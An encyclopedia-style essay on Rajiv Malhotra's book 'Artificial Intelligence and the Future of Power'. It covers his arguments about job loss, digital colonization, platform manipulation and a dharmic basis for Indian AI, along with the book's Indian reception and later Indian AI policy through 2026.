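# Rajiv Malhotra's "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power" and an Indian view of AI

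## The book, its author and what it means by AI

Rajiv Malhotra's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power* (2021) is about how artificial intelligence (AI) shifts power between workers and employers, between countries, and between people and the companies that hold data about them. Malhotra, an Indian-American writer who trained in physics and computer science, expects the gains to go to a few people and states. He worries most about India, which he thinks could become a "digital colony" of the United States and China. He uses "digital colonization" to mean a country's dependence on foreign owners of data, platforms and AI, which he likens to colonial rule. He writes for general readers and Indian policymakers, and he means to alarm them. The introduction opens with a line from the Ramayana, a Sanskrit epic, about how rarely people speak or hear unpleasant truths.

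### The author and his earlier work

Malhotra was born in New Delhi in 1950 and took a physics degree at St. Stephen's College in Delhi. He moved to the United States in the early 1970s for a doctorate in physics, then changed to computer science and specialised in AI. In *The 5 Battlegrounds*, a set of extracts and articles on his website, he recalls that the field then aimed at algorithms for activities such as chess, and that the best program could only just beat an average player. Much American university research at the time served the military. According to an article on his *Book Review* page, Malhotra obtained security clearance so that he could go with his professor to meetings at the Pentagon. He later became a corporate vice-president at ITT, an American company that worked on optical fibre and on speech recognition for fighter pilots.

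In 1994 Malhotra set up the Infinity Foundation in Princeton, New Jersey, a nonprofit to promote dialogue between Eastern and Western thought. Its first projects included studies of consciousness, and it has since given more than 400 grants for research, education and community work. In an interview with Abhivardhan and Bhattacharyya, in their journal article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power* (which has the same title as the book), he said that he had studied AI nearly fifty years earlier and then left it for the humanities. He returned to it about five years before the book came out. His formal training therefore predates the methods he writes about, but he has long been interested in the main question of the book's philosophical chapters, which is whether step-by-step procedures can account for a mind.

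Malhotra made his name with polemical books about India and the West. In *Breaking India* (2011) he accused American and European churches, academics and foundations of encouraging separate identities among Dravidians, the peoples of southern India, and Dalits, the castes once called untouchable. *Being Different* (2011) sets out what he sees as irreconcilable differences between Indian traditions and the Abrahamic religions, and *The Battle for Sanskrit* (2016) attacks the work of the American Sanskrit scholar Sheldon Pollock. In 2015 the scholars Richard Fox Young and Andrew Nicholson alleged that Malhotra's *Indra's Net* (2014) plagiarised Nicholson's work. Malhotra replied that he had cited Nicholson about thirty times, and in a revised edition he replaced most of those references with Sanskrit sources.

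Scholars and journalists widely describe Malhotra as a proponent of Hindutva, the political ideology that defines the Indian nation by its Hindu culture. He describes his work as decolonizing the study of India. In *A Dharma Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the organisation AI and Faith, he writes that Hindus who do this work "often get branded as nationalists".

Two terms from the earlier books carry over into the book on AI. The first is Western universalism, Malhotra's name for treating Western history and ideas as the standard for all humanity. In *The threats of 'Western Universalism'*, a review for the newspaper *Business Standard*, Ajit Balakrishnan gives the example of Malhotra's complaint that Western intellectuals equate the Black Lives Matter movement with the struggles of Dalits, as though India's jatis, the hereditary communities of the caste system, were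 races. Malhotra argues that an AI system that learns about India from Western writing will take on the Western standard along with the facts. His example in the essay for AI and Faith is the swastika, a sign of good fortune across India that a system trained on Western texts will associate with violence and fascism.

The Conversation's *How AI could change our relationship with religion* explains the other term, dharma, in its familiar Hindu sense of righteousness, one of four aims of human life beside artha (prosperity), kama (pleasure) and moksha (spiritual fulfilment). Malhotra usually means something wider, the ethical and spiritual order shared by the traditions that began in India (Hinduism, Buddhism, Jainism and Sikhism). Both senses appear in the AI book, for instance where he laments that Indians now pursue artha and kama without dharma. Some scholars of religion object that the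 wide sense neglects real differences among and within these traditions. Malhotra answers that he claims only that they share an underlying unity, not that they are the same.

### Five battlegrounds

The book runs to 520 pages, of which about 100, by Balakrishnan's count, are appendix, glossary, bibliography, notes and index. Part One, "Algorithm versus Being", takes up 255 pages. It starts with a primer on AI for readers with no technical background and then gives one chapter to each of four battlegrounds. Part Two deals with India in five chapters and 138 pages. A battleground, in Malhotra's vocabulary, is an area where AI upsets an existing balance of power. He names five:

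1. Jobs and economic development: who keeps work and income as machines take over tasks.
2. World power: the contest between the United States and China, and the fate of the countries caught between them.
3. Agency: whether people direct their own choices or leave them to digital platforms.
4. The self: whether a person is a set of computations or a conscious being.
5. India's future: what the other four contests do to one large, poor and badly prepared country.

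The title of Part One, "Algorithm versus being", comes from the fourth of these. It is Malhotra's phrase for the conflict between seeing a person as a set of computations and seeing them as a conscious self, which he calls the real clash of civilisations. By using it for the whole of Part One, he signals that he regards the struggles over jobs, territory and attention as parts of a dispute about what human beings are. A reader can reject his metaphysics and still accept much of what he writes about the labour market, because those arguments rest on different evidence.

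India is more a case in which the other four contests happen at once than a fifth kind of contest. Malhotra's predictions for it are conditional. In a passage that readers collected for Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power Quotes*, he describes Part Two as a "thought experiment" about where India could be heading "if the present trajectory continues". His tone elsewhere is much more certain.

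### Equilibrium, chaos and a new balance

Malhotra settled on the battlegrounds after several rounds of restructuring, and he connects them with one idea about change. In each area, parties with opposed interests had reached a kind of balance before AI arrived. For example, business owners wanted profit, workers wanted wages, and they had a precarious settlement. AI breaks it because old jobs disappear suddenly, while the best new ones appear where education and capital are already plentiful. Malhotra calls the chaos that follows inevitable. Eventually, he argues, a new equilibrium will form "and a new kind of world will emerge".

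The same sequence applies to states. He compares China's use of AI with Britain's use of the Industrial Revolution, which lifted Britain above its rivals and left other countries as colonies. It also applies to digital platforms and their users, who have opposing interests in privacy, data rights and free speech. He notes that the companies understand the game and play it skilfully, while most users do not know that they are in one. In the dispute over the self, one side defends consciousness as primary and the other regards the mind as a biological mechanism. He thinks AI's practical success has shifted the balance towards the second side.

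The idea also explains his urgency. He expects the leaders in AI to extend their lead, because dominance brings profits that pay for further investment, until the gap between leaders and laggards becomes "practically impossible to close". A country's conduct during the chaotic years would then determine its place in the order that follows, which makes delay more dangerous for India than a clumsy policy.

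The scheme works well for organising a long book but is weaker as a theory. Malhotra does not say how long the chaos would last or how anyone could recognise the new equilibrium, so almost any upheaval would seem to confirm the theory. He does describe one grim possible outcome, in which elites come to see the jobless masses as a burden and argue for reducing the population, after which an entirely different world settles into place. This is far more speculative than a forecast about wages, and describing both in terms of equilibrium makes them look more alike than they are.

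### How much the word "AI" covers

Malhotra explicitly uses "AI" as an umbrella term for the technique itself and "the entire ecosystem of technologies that AI propels forward", including quantum computing, semiconductors, nanotechnology, medical technology, brain-machine interfaces, robotics, aerospace and 5G mobile networks. He accepts that these are separate fields but groups them because AI draws on all of them and speeds each one up, so that together they give their owner more power than they would separately.

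This broad definition suits a book about power. A country may train excellent programmers and still rely on foreigners for chips, networks, handsets and operating systems, and a narrow definition of AI would exclude that reliance. Malhotra's complaint that Indians buy mostly Chinese hardware and use it to reach American platforms belongs in a book on AI only because he defines AI so broadly.

Some of Malhotra's evidence about AI concerns digital technology in general. To show that the United States and China dominate AI, he quotes a 2019 report by the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development. Only one of the figures he quotes is specific to AI, the 78 per cent of AI patent filings that came from China, the United States and Japan together. The others give the combined American and Chinese share of patents on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies (75 per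 cent), of spending on internet-connected devices (50 per cent), of the cloud computing market (at least 75 per cent) and of the market value of the 70 largest digital platforms (90 per cent). These figures are relevant because AI needs cloud computing and uses platform data, but they cannot show how far ahead in AI either country was. He similarly bases his prediction of how fast AI will spread on how quickly people took up telephones and smartphones.

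The definition of AI, elsewhere broad enough to include aerospace, is also too narrow in places. In an unsigned review on Malhotra's site, a forbes.com columnist who liked the book overall faults the opening chapter for equating AI with deep learning, the method in which layered networks of simple computing units learn patterns from examples. The confusion does limited damage to the argument about jobs or geopolitics because, as the columnist concedes, deep learning was the main way modern AI would affect them. It matters more where Malhotra moves from what one kind of system can do to what machines in general will become.

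The columnist also objects to Malhotra's description of big data as a foundational concept of AI. Malhotra uses the term for the large stores of records about people and things on which AI systems are trained, such as clicks, purchases, messages, faces, movements and genetic samples. He regards these records as a raw material, like the plants from which drug companies extract medicines, and as national property that India gives away. The columnist replies that big data is "just a lot of data" and that smaller collections are enough for many specialised systems. The columnist is right on the technical point, but Malhotra's claim is an economic one about who owns a valuable input. It holds for the systems that interest him most, because a platform needs records on a huge scale to predict the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people.

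### A book of 2020

Malhotra's page for the book, *AI & The Future of Power* (2020), gives the publication date as 25 December 2020, while the publisher gives 1 January 2021. The book refers throughout to the events of 2020. Malhotra expects the coronavirus pandemic to worsen the unemployment that AI causes, and cites an estimate that the pandemic could push another half a billion people into poverty. He also calls the pandemic a "hinge point" in history because governments used AI to manage it, which sped up the spread of AI.

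Malhotra judges two Indian technology decisions of 2020 by whether they leave India owning the technology, and he thinks neither does. After a clash with China on the Himalayan border, the Indian government banned a number of Chinese apps. Malhotra approves of the ban but calls it defensive and reactive, since keeping an app out does not build a better one at home. In the same year the Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio announced that it would work with Google on a smartphone operating system based on Android, Google's software for phones. Malhotra asks who would control the source code of both the Indian version and Android itself. Without that control, he argues, the Indian version would soon fall behind and Jio would remain permanently dependent.

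The book came out almost two years before ChatGPT, and the AI systems it describes mostly rank posts, profile users and watch public spaces. Malhotra repeatedly describes a loop in which a platform offers a free service and records what each user clicks, likes and shares. Software uses this record to model the person's tastes and weaknesses. The platform then selects whatever will hold the person's attention and feeds the reaction back into the model. Much of this account draws on Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and treats the companies' capture of personal data as theft. Malhotra's surveillance examples include a deal in which the Chinese firm CloudWalk supplied Zimbabwe with monitoring technology in return for facial data on Zimbabwean citizens.

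Malhotra comes closest to describing a chatbot in a passage on what he calls artificial emotional intelligence. He expects machines to read and respond to feelings well enough to substitute for human company. In a later article he sets out the stages: the machine learns a user's emotions, gains trust, offers harmless advice, becomes a companion and finally steers behaviour as its developers wish. He is less concerned about machines with the full range of human intellectual abilities. In the 2021 interview he described progress towards them as gradual, like climbing a flight of steps, and said he worried about practical systems close at hand, which companies were beginning to close off from outside view.

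## Malhotra's argument, from lost jobs to a dharmic basis for AI

### Why automation might not create new work this time

Malhotra starts his case on jobs with the standard argument against him. Economists who expect AI to create as many jobs as it destroys point to the Luddites, the British handloom weavers who smashed power looms in the nineteenth century. The weavers did lose work and wages, but mechanisation produced wealth that its owners reinvested, and later generations lived better. On pages 83 and 84 of the book, Malhotra accepts this history and describes a pattern with three stages:

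1. Machines reduce the number of workers in an old line of work.
2. The surplus workers move to other sectors and raise production there.
3. Goods become cheaper, and the general standard of living rises.

Western farm workers moved into factories in this way, and factory workers later moved into services. Malhotra doubts that people displaced by AI will find other work so easily, partly because of the speed of the change. Farm machinery spread over several generations, so middle-aged farm hands could stay on the land while their children took factory jobs. Malhotra cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain & Company that automation would displace workers two to three times faster than the earlier shifts out of farming and manufacturing. People would lose their occupations in mid-career, "too young to retire but too old to retrain easily".

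He also cites figures on how fast people adopt new devices. The telephone took 75 years to reach fifty million users and the mobile phone took 12, while the number of smartphones doubled from one billion to two billion in four years. These figures are weak evidence about jobs, and much less relevant than the Bain forecast, because a company takes longer to reorganise its work around AI than a person takes to buy a phone.

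On page 98 Malhotra gives a different reason, which would hold even if AI spread slowly. Earlier machines did not replace judgement, intuition and creativity, so displaced workers could move to tasks that needed those abilities. He sees AI entering those tasks too, in medicine, transport, the media and the arts. He admits that nobody knows whether some human ability will always be beyond machines. This argument implies a lasting loss of work, but Malhotra tends to mix it with his argument about speed, which implies one or two very hard generations.

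Malhotra expects mass unemployment alongside a shortage of specialists, and on page 87 he predicts an "unemployable class" and a middle class that might virtually disappear. He cites a Credit Suisse estimate that the richest 1 per cent already own 45 per cent of the world's wealth. He calls taxing the rich to support the poor "at best, idealistic", because he thinks nobody has explained how to make rich people less greedy. Yet in a passage that Goodreads users collected, he points out that robots pay no taxes and buy no houses, and he concludes that governments will need entirely new laws. He explains why the usual remedies would fail more clearly than he explains what the new laws should contain.

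### Why India would fare worse

Malhotra complains on page 261 that most reports on AI and Indian jobs take a Western framework and fill in Indian statistics. He says they concentrate on large companies and treat the poorest 500 million Indians as an afterthought, and that many rely on executives' answers to leading survey questions.

He then argues that even a large number of new jobs would not help the people who lose the old ones. Those people have little schooling, while the new jobs will go to a small, well-educated group, many of whom will work for foreign multinationals. The new work will cluster in places such as Silicon Valley and Bengaluru, the centre of India's software industry. Employers will prefer young people to displaced middle-aged workers. Retraining could in principle close these gaps, but nobody has made a credible commitment to pay for it, and he suspects that some business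 leaders promise it for public relations.

This is the best part of his case on jobs because it does not depend on the disputed total. Even if AI created as many jobs in India as it destroyed, a fifty-year-old clerk in a small town could still be permanently out of work. His support for the point about geography is weaker. He quotes the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, which expects industrial automation to widen regional inequality within advanced economies. He applies this finding about rich countries to India, though he criticises other people's reports for doing the same.

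India's schools make retraining harder. Malhotra reports on page 299 that half of grade-five children cannot read a grade-two text, and fewer than 30 per cent of grade-three children can do basic subtraction. About two thirds of the workforce have only an eighth-grade education. More encouragingly, he reports that Indian corporate employees are among the keenest in the world to learn digital technology. But multinationals quickly hire the best graduates, whose education Indian taxpayers funded.

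He also rejects the idea that a young population is a "demographic dividend". Young people can work, he writes, but they also need to be fed, and the economy cannot create jobs fast enough for them. He argues that migration from Bangladesh and Nepal adds to the burden, and calls India's population an "albatross" that will amplify the problems of AI.

Malhotra is pessimistic even about the software industry, which brought millions of Indians good salaries, because he thinks it rests on labour arbitrage, or profiting from a wage gap by selling cheaper Indian labour to foreign clients. On page 278 he compares it to a contractor who brings poor villagers from Bihar, in eastern India, to a building site in Delhi. The contractor makes a quick profit, and the labourers send money home and perhaps buy a scooter or a smartphone that makes them the envy of the village. But they own no part of the building,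 and when it is finished they must look for another site.

Malhotra gives several reasons why the model is self-defeating. Indian wages must stay well below those in the client country, which encourages the best engineers to emigrate. Poorer countries can underbid India, and client countries can tighten their immigration rules. AI adds to the danger because automation removes much of the advantage of low wages. He fears that India will repeat the model anyway, because its planners see supplying labour to foreign clients as the main opportunity in AI. He adds that Indian founders often sell their companies, citing Halli Labs and Sigmoid Labs, two AI start-ups that Google bought.

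### From free data to digital colonies

The labourers' lack of ownership is also central to digital colonization, which Malhotra describes on pages 107 to 127. It starts when a poor country lets foreign companies collect its data for free, often without knowing who has taken what. The companies use the data to build AI products, which they sell back to the country that supplied it. The profits pay for more computing, research and data collection, which make the next products better. Latecomers fall further behind and eventually give up, becoming "in effect, a dependent nation or even a virtual colony". In support, Malhotra cites a United Nations warning that developing countries could end up in a "data trap", stuck in the low-value part of the business.

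He uses shares from the UN's 2019 report, such as the 90 per cent of the largest platforms' market value held by the United States and China, to show how far this had gone. For the future, he cites a forecast by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI could raise world output by up to 14 per cent, or almost $16 trillion, by 2030. China would gain about $7 trillion and North America $3.7 trillion, together about two thirds of the total. Unequal gains alone would not make the other countries colonies, since they too would be richer. His conclusion that they would become colonies depends on his claim about who owns the data and the products.

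Malhotra bases his remedy on an analogy with medicine. In his essay for AI and Faith, he recounts how drug companies took plants from poor countries, isolated the active molecule and patented it. After decades of this, international rules gave the source countries some protection. He wants similar protection for data, which rich countries have avoided treating as intellectual property, though they complain loudly when others steal intellectual property from them. In the 2021 interview reproduced on his site, he asked why India lets foreigners have such data at all. He criticised Yogi Adityanath, chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, for using foreign contractors at the Kumbh Mela, a huge Hindu pilgrimage, when Indian universities could have bid for the work.

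On page 116, Malhotra compares the technology companies to the East India Company, which began in 1600 as a modest trading firm and came to collect taxes, run courts and command armies across much of India. He writes that no Indian company belongs to the new group, and that the Indians who hold top posts in American firms are employees, not owners. The East India Company could force people to obey it, whereas Malhotra acknowledges that the technology companies have no armies, at least not directly. He thinks they don't need armies because they know people intimately enough to steer their choices, so his colonial argument depends heavily on his account of the mind.

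### Five stages of attachment and the "happy moron"

Malhotra expects a machine to gain emotional influence over a person in five stages, from learning the user's emotions to steering behaviour. The stages also appear in *AI and the Battle for Agency*, an extract posted by the book's publisher, Rupa Publications. Each stage makes the next one easier. A model of someone's emotions helps the machine win trust, and a person who has taken good advice about films may then take advice about a career or a marriage. The machine needs no feelings of its own and does not have to be perfect. Malhotra remarks on page 156 that people are not perfect at emotional work either.

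The result is moronization, his word for people losing memory, attention and judgement as they hand decisions to machines. On page 161 he describes a sequence in which people stop remembering what they can look up, their attention spans shorten, and their study habits decline. Social media meanwhile inflates their egos with likes and followers until their self-esteem depends on the platform. He compares this to outsourcing, in which the supplier learns more about the client's affairs and the client becomes less able to manage alone. He calls users who enjoy the arrangement "happy morons". At a 2021 conference, he described the perfect moron as someone who lets Netflix choose the film and a network choose whom to date.

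The insult covers two claims. One is that memory and attention are getting worse, which psychologists could measure. The other is that people are giving up control of their lives. This second claim matters more to his argument about power, and it does not depend on the first, since even someone with an excellent memory could give up that control.

Malhotra's chief opponent is the bestselling Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom he accuses of explicitly urging people to surrender their decisions to Google. The passages quoted by Rupa Publications do not quite support the charge. Harari predicts, without necessarily welcoming it, that many people "would be happy" to let such a system advise them, and that they would have to give up the idea of the free individual. Stronger evidence for Malhotra's argument is a patent application that Microsoft filed in 2013 for devices that monitor users,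 detect abnormal behaviour and alert doctors, insurers or even the police. Malhotra asks who would decide what counts as normal.

He also thinks liberal societies are badly placed to resist. On page 225 he argues that "the products of humanism are defeating the myth of humanism". In his account, humanism holds that people create their own meaning, and liberalism holds that they should follow their own choices. That freedom led to modern science, which produced machines that can shape those choices. He says people hand over their free will because doing so is pleasant.

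### Two ways of taking the self apart

Malhotra's alternative comes from Vedanta, a group of Hindu philosophical schools that interpret the Upanishads, the texts at the end of the Vedas. On page 214 he compares Vedanta with scientific reductionism, the method of explaining a system by breaking it into smaller and smaller parts. He finds that the two begin similarly, since both deny that the everyday self is what it seems.

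In Malhotra's account, reductionists divide a person into sensations, emotions and thoughts, and then divide these into physical processes that work like algorithms. They find only physical parts, none of which is a self. They hold that the feeling of being one person survives because it was useful in evolution, much as a team with a shared identity tends to beat one without it.

Practitioners of Vedanta also examine bodily, mental and emotional states and conclude that the ego is a false unity. They then turn to the person doing the examining and ask, "Who am I?" Malhotra lists several ways to pursue the question: knowledge, deep meditation, action without any sense of being the one who acts, and complete surrender to the divine. When the ego dissolves, what remains is the Atman, the permanent Self from which all experience springs. In the essay for AI and Faith, he explains that dharma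 traditions locate the divine, and lasting bliss, within the person. Virtual reality, wearable devices and eventually implants draw attention outward, to pleasures that somebody else supplies. He grants that such devices may relieve depression and suicidal thoughts, but he doubts companies will stop there.

Malhotra calls this conflict algorithm versus being, but he weakens the usual way of stating it when he concedes on page 209 that artificial systems are not conscious and that "intelligence can be independent of consciousness". If so, a machine's ability to read emotions or write poetry doesn't show whether consciousness is a product of matter, and a believer in the Atman could accept every achievement of AI without changing any doctrine.

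His complaint may still be right as a claim about what people come to believe. He writes that AI's success has "empowered" the view of humans as machines, and that the debate is tilting towards materialism. People may draw that conclusion from working technology even though it does not follow. Finding out whether they do would take surveys rather than philosophical argument. The practical danger he describes also remains, because a company can profit from treating customers as bundles of predictable reactions whether or not that is all they are.

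### From obsolete workers to depopulation

On page 250, Malhotra combines his arguments about jobs and about the mind in what he calls "the crash of civilization". Some thinkers already propose separating work from social status and guaranteeing everyone's basic needs, including entertainment. He thinks they are preparing the public to accept being useless. People without work would live on customised pleasures, and a small, technologically enhanced elite would rule them. Malhotra adds that "the humans being downgraded will still need to be fed".

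Malhotra expects the elite to tire of the expense. In a passage that a reviewer quotes on his site, he predicts that "the elites will argue their case for depopulating the earth". They would see the masses as parasites, and several decades of what he calls a "digital genocide of sorts" would reduce the population painlessly. He intends this as a warning. The blurb on Malhotra's page for the book is more cautious and leaves open whether depopulation will "become eventually unavoidable". The idea was still prominent in the book's publicity. Infinity Foundation (2021) included "Depopulation" and "Useless Masses" among its two-minute animated videos on the book's major points.

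Malhotra supports the forecast with a chain of motives. He argues that AI makes workers unnecessary, supporting them costs money, and the people who pay control the machines, so they will want fewer dependants. His evidence on unemployment and inequality supports only the beginning of this chain. The final step is a guess about what rich people will want, and it leaves out other possibilities, such as voters forcing them to pay or machines making support cheap. When he describes India's population as an albatross, he uses some of the same reasoning about cost that he fears from the elites, though he uses it to argue for urgent government action on jobs and basic services.

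### An Indian narrative for AI

Malhotra explains why India is so exposed using a distinction from Indian metaphysics between a person's physical body and mental body. In passages collected on Goodreads, he says a nation's physical body is its territory, infrastructure and resources, and its mental body is its people's identity, confidence and spirituality. He thinks both are weak in India.

On the physical side, salaries and the fight against insurgents take much of the defence budget, leaving too little for research. In an article on what he calls the military-industrial-academic complex, Malhotra contrasts this with the United States, where defence grants to universities helped produce the internet and driverless cars. He also dismisses the hope that India can rely on soft power, meaning influence through culture and persuasion. He notes that yoga is popular everywhere, but that an American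 body, the Yoga Alliance, is trying to standardise it apart from Indian traditions. He draws the same lesson from the epics, in which Rama tried to persuade the demon king Ravana and Krishna tried to persuade the prince Duryodhana, but war was still necessary in both cases.

On the mental side, Malhotra fears what he calls "breaking India forces". On page 349 he names "evangelists, Islamists, and Maoists", and claims that their foreign sponsors know how to use AI for mass psychological manipulation. He calls the danger imminent because the groups have international connections and their sponsors have technical skill. These reasons suggest only that they could run such a campaign. The three labels are also very broad, and "evangelists" includes people whose only aim is to win converts.

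Malhotra also sees a less obvious danger in the data that developers use to train AI. In the essay for AI and Faith, he compares an algorithm to a child whose idea of right and wrong depends on home, school and reading. Wikipedia is a common training source, and he argues that many of its entries on dharma rest on colonial scholarship. One example is the Sanskrit word *arya*, an adjective meaning noble, which European scholars turned into the name of a race. He also rejects the theory that Aryans invaded India, though most linguists accept that speakers of Indo-European languages migrated there. He believes that the dharma traditions lost control of their own scholarship under a thousand years of foreign rule, while Jews, Christians and Muslims kept control of theirs.

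To address these problems, Malhotra proposes an Indian "grand narrative", a shared account of the country's values that would form the basis of its own AI platforms. He argues on page 324 that AI strengthens whatever values its owners build into it, and that those values currently come from American companies or the Chinese state. He thinks an Indian narrative rooted in Vedic thought would give the population a common identity. He thinks it would also protect individuals, because people anchored in dharma think harder about consequences and are less easily swayed by offers of wealth and pleasure.

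The proposal is hard to reconcile with two things Malhotra says elsewhere. He praises dharma because it has no single authoritative book and can adapt to each age, and he mentions that people often ask him, "Which version of Hindu Dharma do you want to advocate?" Whoever trained an Indian system would have to choose a version, and he warns that rival choices of text could set Hindus against one another. He also objects to foreign platforms because they shape people's minds without their noticing. Yet on page 359 he proposes that India use AI to control volatile situations by policing and by spreading the grand narrative. That would transfer the power to shape minds to India without returning it to the individual. He left the practical details to a planned sequel, which was to show how India could leap ten to twenty years ahead.

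## How India received the book, and other Indian views of AI

Most Indian reviewers praised Malhotra's book, and nearly all of them wrote within six months of its publication. His website lists 22 items under *Reviews & Media Coverage*, none dated later than June 2021. The list makes the reception look broader than it was. Several items are Malhotra's own writing, including an extract in the *Times of India* and his essay for AI and Faith. The item from *The Statesman* is a review by the news agency IANS that other newspapers also ran. One of them, Lokmat Times, published it as *'Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power' a grim wake-up call* (2021), with a disclaimer that it came straight from the agency's feed and no editor had checked it.

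### A friendly first round

The IANS reviewer, in *'Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power' a grim wake-up call*, calls the book "seminal" and mostly quotes from it. Balakrishnan also mostly explains the argument, which he thinks deserves a careful read because Malhotra has worked in computing. He repeats Malhotra's comparison of China and India, whose economies were about the same size in the 1980s, though China's is now five times as large. Malhotra attributes China's lead to its having escaped long foreign rule. Balakrishnan doesn't ask whether schooling or economic reform might explain it better. *Swarajya*, a right-leaning magazine, said every policymaker should read the book.

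The review in the journal *Current Science* carries more weight because its author, Y. Narahari, is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. Narahari admits that Malhotra's questions about mass unemployment and enslavement to technology may look exaggerated, but finds them too well argued to dismiss. He thinks the half about India is the best part of the book. He also repeats the book's estimate that India trails the United States and China by at least a decade, but adds no evidence of his own.

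Malhotra's site also prints ten endorsements, one of which praises *Being Different* instead. The best-known endorsers are Anil Kakodkar, a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, and Vijay Bhatkar, who led the building of India's first supercomputer. Both mainly welcome the debate they expect the book to start, and Bhatkar predicts it will have critics on both sides.

### Objections and Malhotra's replies

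The blogger Anuradha Goyal disagrees with little in the book but finds it lopsided. In *Artificial Intelligence and Future of Power by Rajiv Malhotra*, she points out that many Indians earn their living through the free platforms Malhotra attacks, and doubts that anyone wants to return to life before the internet. She also thinks he underrates how quickly a new technology can displace the leaders of the last one. She finds the book so repetitive that it could be half as long, and says its few remedies are for governments, with almost nothing an individual could do.

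Malhotra responded to the charge of one-sidedness, though not to Goyal herself, at a panel discussion in 2021. According to Banerjea's *Tech Leaders Discussion on Rajiv Malhotra's AI Book*, he said that AI has many benefits but that they already get plenty of attention. That is a fair defence of a book meant as a warning, but it is less help to a minister who has to weigh gains against losses when deciding whether to encourage a technology.

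The same panel produced a better argument about dependence. M. Vidyasagar, a former director of the Indian defence ministry's AI laboratory, said that India would keep its access to the basic tools of AI because they were open source, meaning anyone may copy and change them. He said the government should supply networks and interfaces in Indian languages instead of writing an AI policy. Malhotra replied that Microsoft had just acquired an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3, and that open-source code is little use without the data and years of testing behind a finished product.

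Shailesh Kumar, chief data scientist at Reliance Jio, agreed with Malhotra on this point. He said that companies give software away when they know the recipients cannot become competitors, and that Google could release its TensorFlow toolkit safely because it kept its data. He listed five layers that India buys from abroad: chips, computers, software, data and AI. A supplier at any layer could cut the country off. But he disagreed with Malhotra about work. Malhotra expected companies such as Amazon to displace shopkeepers and street vendors, while Kumar said Jio's system helps small neighbourhood shops manage their stock and prices instead of driving them out of business.

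Arun Teja Polcumpally, then a doctoral student at O.P. Jindal Global University, wrote one of the few critical academic reviews. He calls the analysis of jobs "biased" because AI would create work that hardly counts as a job today, such as keeping people company. Malhotra had already answered this on page 100, where he accepts that such jobs will appear but says they will not make up for those lost, though neither man gives figures. Polcumpally also defends Indian universities that use foreign software, since no Indian product works as well and no law protects the data. He finds the attack on Western sociology extreme and objects that traditions also rest on the knowledge of an earlier time. He agrees with Malhotra that removing names from records does not protect people, because a company can still predict and exploit the behaviour of a family or a region. Both would make personal data the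 intellectual property of the individual, so that a firm would need permission each time it used the data.

David Teich, the American columnist who corrected Malhotra's account of deep learning, accepts the chapter on jobs almost entirely. He had already been predicting that AI would destroy far more jobs than it created, and admits that this inclines him to agree. He rejects the chapter on the self as too metaphysical. He argues that people can work out what is ethical by looking at what works best in the world, without returning to beliefs older than science.

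An unnamed reviewer for the magazine Manushi admires the book but objects to one of its proposals. The reviewer wants the prime minister and ten other ministers to read it, and goes further than Malhotra by describing a war between dharmic civilisation and "asuric", or demonic, ones. Malhotra wonders whether India could borrow the points and rewards that China and American platforms use to shape behaviour, and use them to "install Vedic principles in society". The reviewer replies that somebody would first have to fix those principles as dogma and enforce them, while dharma rests on the freedom to reason. Malhotra calls the principles "non-negotiable" and concedes in a footnote that the idea raises a conceptual difficulty, which the reviewer hopes the sequel will deal with.

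### Military readers and the missing sequel

Lieutenant General P.J.S. Pannu, a former deputy chief of India's Integrated Defence Staff, reviewed the book for *The Daily Guardian* in January 2021. He recommended it to universities and lawmakers, and thought it could help officers understand future wars. Pannu worried that a robot soldier might obey the company or country that built it instead of the army that deployed it. This is a more specific version of Malhotra's fear of dependence on foreign technology, since a buyer may not be able to inspect the software in an autonomous weapon the way it can inspect a rifle.

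Malhotra, Sastry and Sudarshan present the nine chapters of a later essay collection, *The Power of Future Machines* (2023), as building on the book's framework of five battlegrounds. Pannu wrote a chapter on national security for the collection, which also includes a discussion of the book with the Indian Army Training Command, about forty pages long. The discussion shows that the army was interested, but not that it changed any policy as a result.

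The collection is also the nearest thing to the promised sequel, which was to contain "concrete ideas" but was not among the books listed on Malhotra's website in April 2024. The essays don't make up for its absence, so Goyal's complaint about remedies still stands. In a summary of the collection, the weekly Organiser reports that the geopolitical analyst Velina Tchakarova urges India to invest in research and adopt a national AI strategy, but India had already published one in 2018.

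### The case for using AI everywhere

Indian officials and business leaders usually ask how AI could help supply what the country lacks, such as doctors and good schools. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, wrote India's 2018 AI strategy under the slogan "AI for All". The think tank gave priority to health, farming, education, cities and transport, and proposed that India become a "garage" where developers build AI applications for the rest of the developing world.

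In *Bridgital Nation* (2019), Natarajan Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, and the economist Roopa Purushothaman argue that AI could ease India's shortages of experts and of jobs for people with modest schooling. If software guides less-trained staff through routine tasks, a rural clinic with one doctor can treat more patients and employ more people. AI would then help fill posts that India has never managed to fill, a possibility that Malhotra's forecast of job losses largely leaves out. In *Battleground 5*, an extract from his book, Malhotra calls NITI Aayog's reports helpful, but elsewhere in the book he dismisses its 2018 paper as rudimentary. Polcumpally agrees that the paper was little more than a list of wishes.

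The other argument for this approach is that India cannot match American and Chinese spending. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, its main public programme for AI, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Tyagi (2026), in *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI*, points out that a handful of American and Chinese companies spend tens of billions on computing. He would instead have the government create demand, make AI easier to adopt and direct public spending to areas where Indian firms can build real ability. Kumar makes a similar case for being a "fast follower" in his book *AI Nation*. According to The Week's *AI Nation book review* (2026), he would adapt existing language models to Indian needs and run them on ordinary processors, which are easier to get than specialised AI chips.

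The government took this outlook to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first global AI summit held in the Global South. The series began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on the existential risks of advanced AI. Nidhi Singh writes in *For People, Planet, and Progress* that by the Delhi summit the focus had shifted to AI's practical effects. In a brief on the IndiaAI Mission, the government's Press Information Bureau is confident that technology can "bridge deep social and economic divides". New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reports that 87 per cent of Indian enterprises have adopted AI and that about $70 billion of investment in AI data centres is under way.

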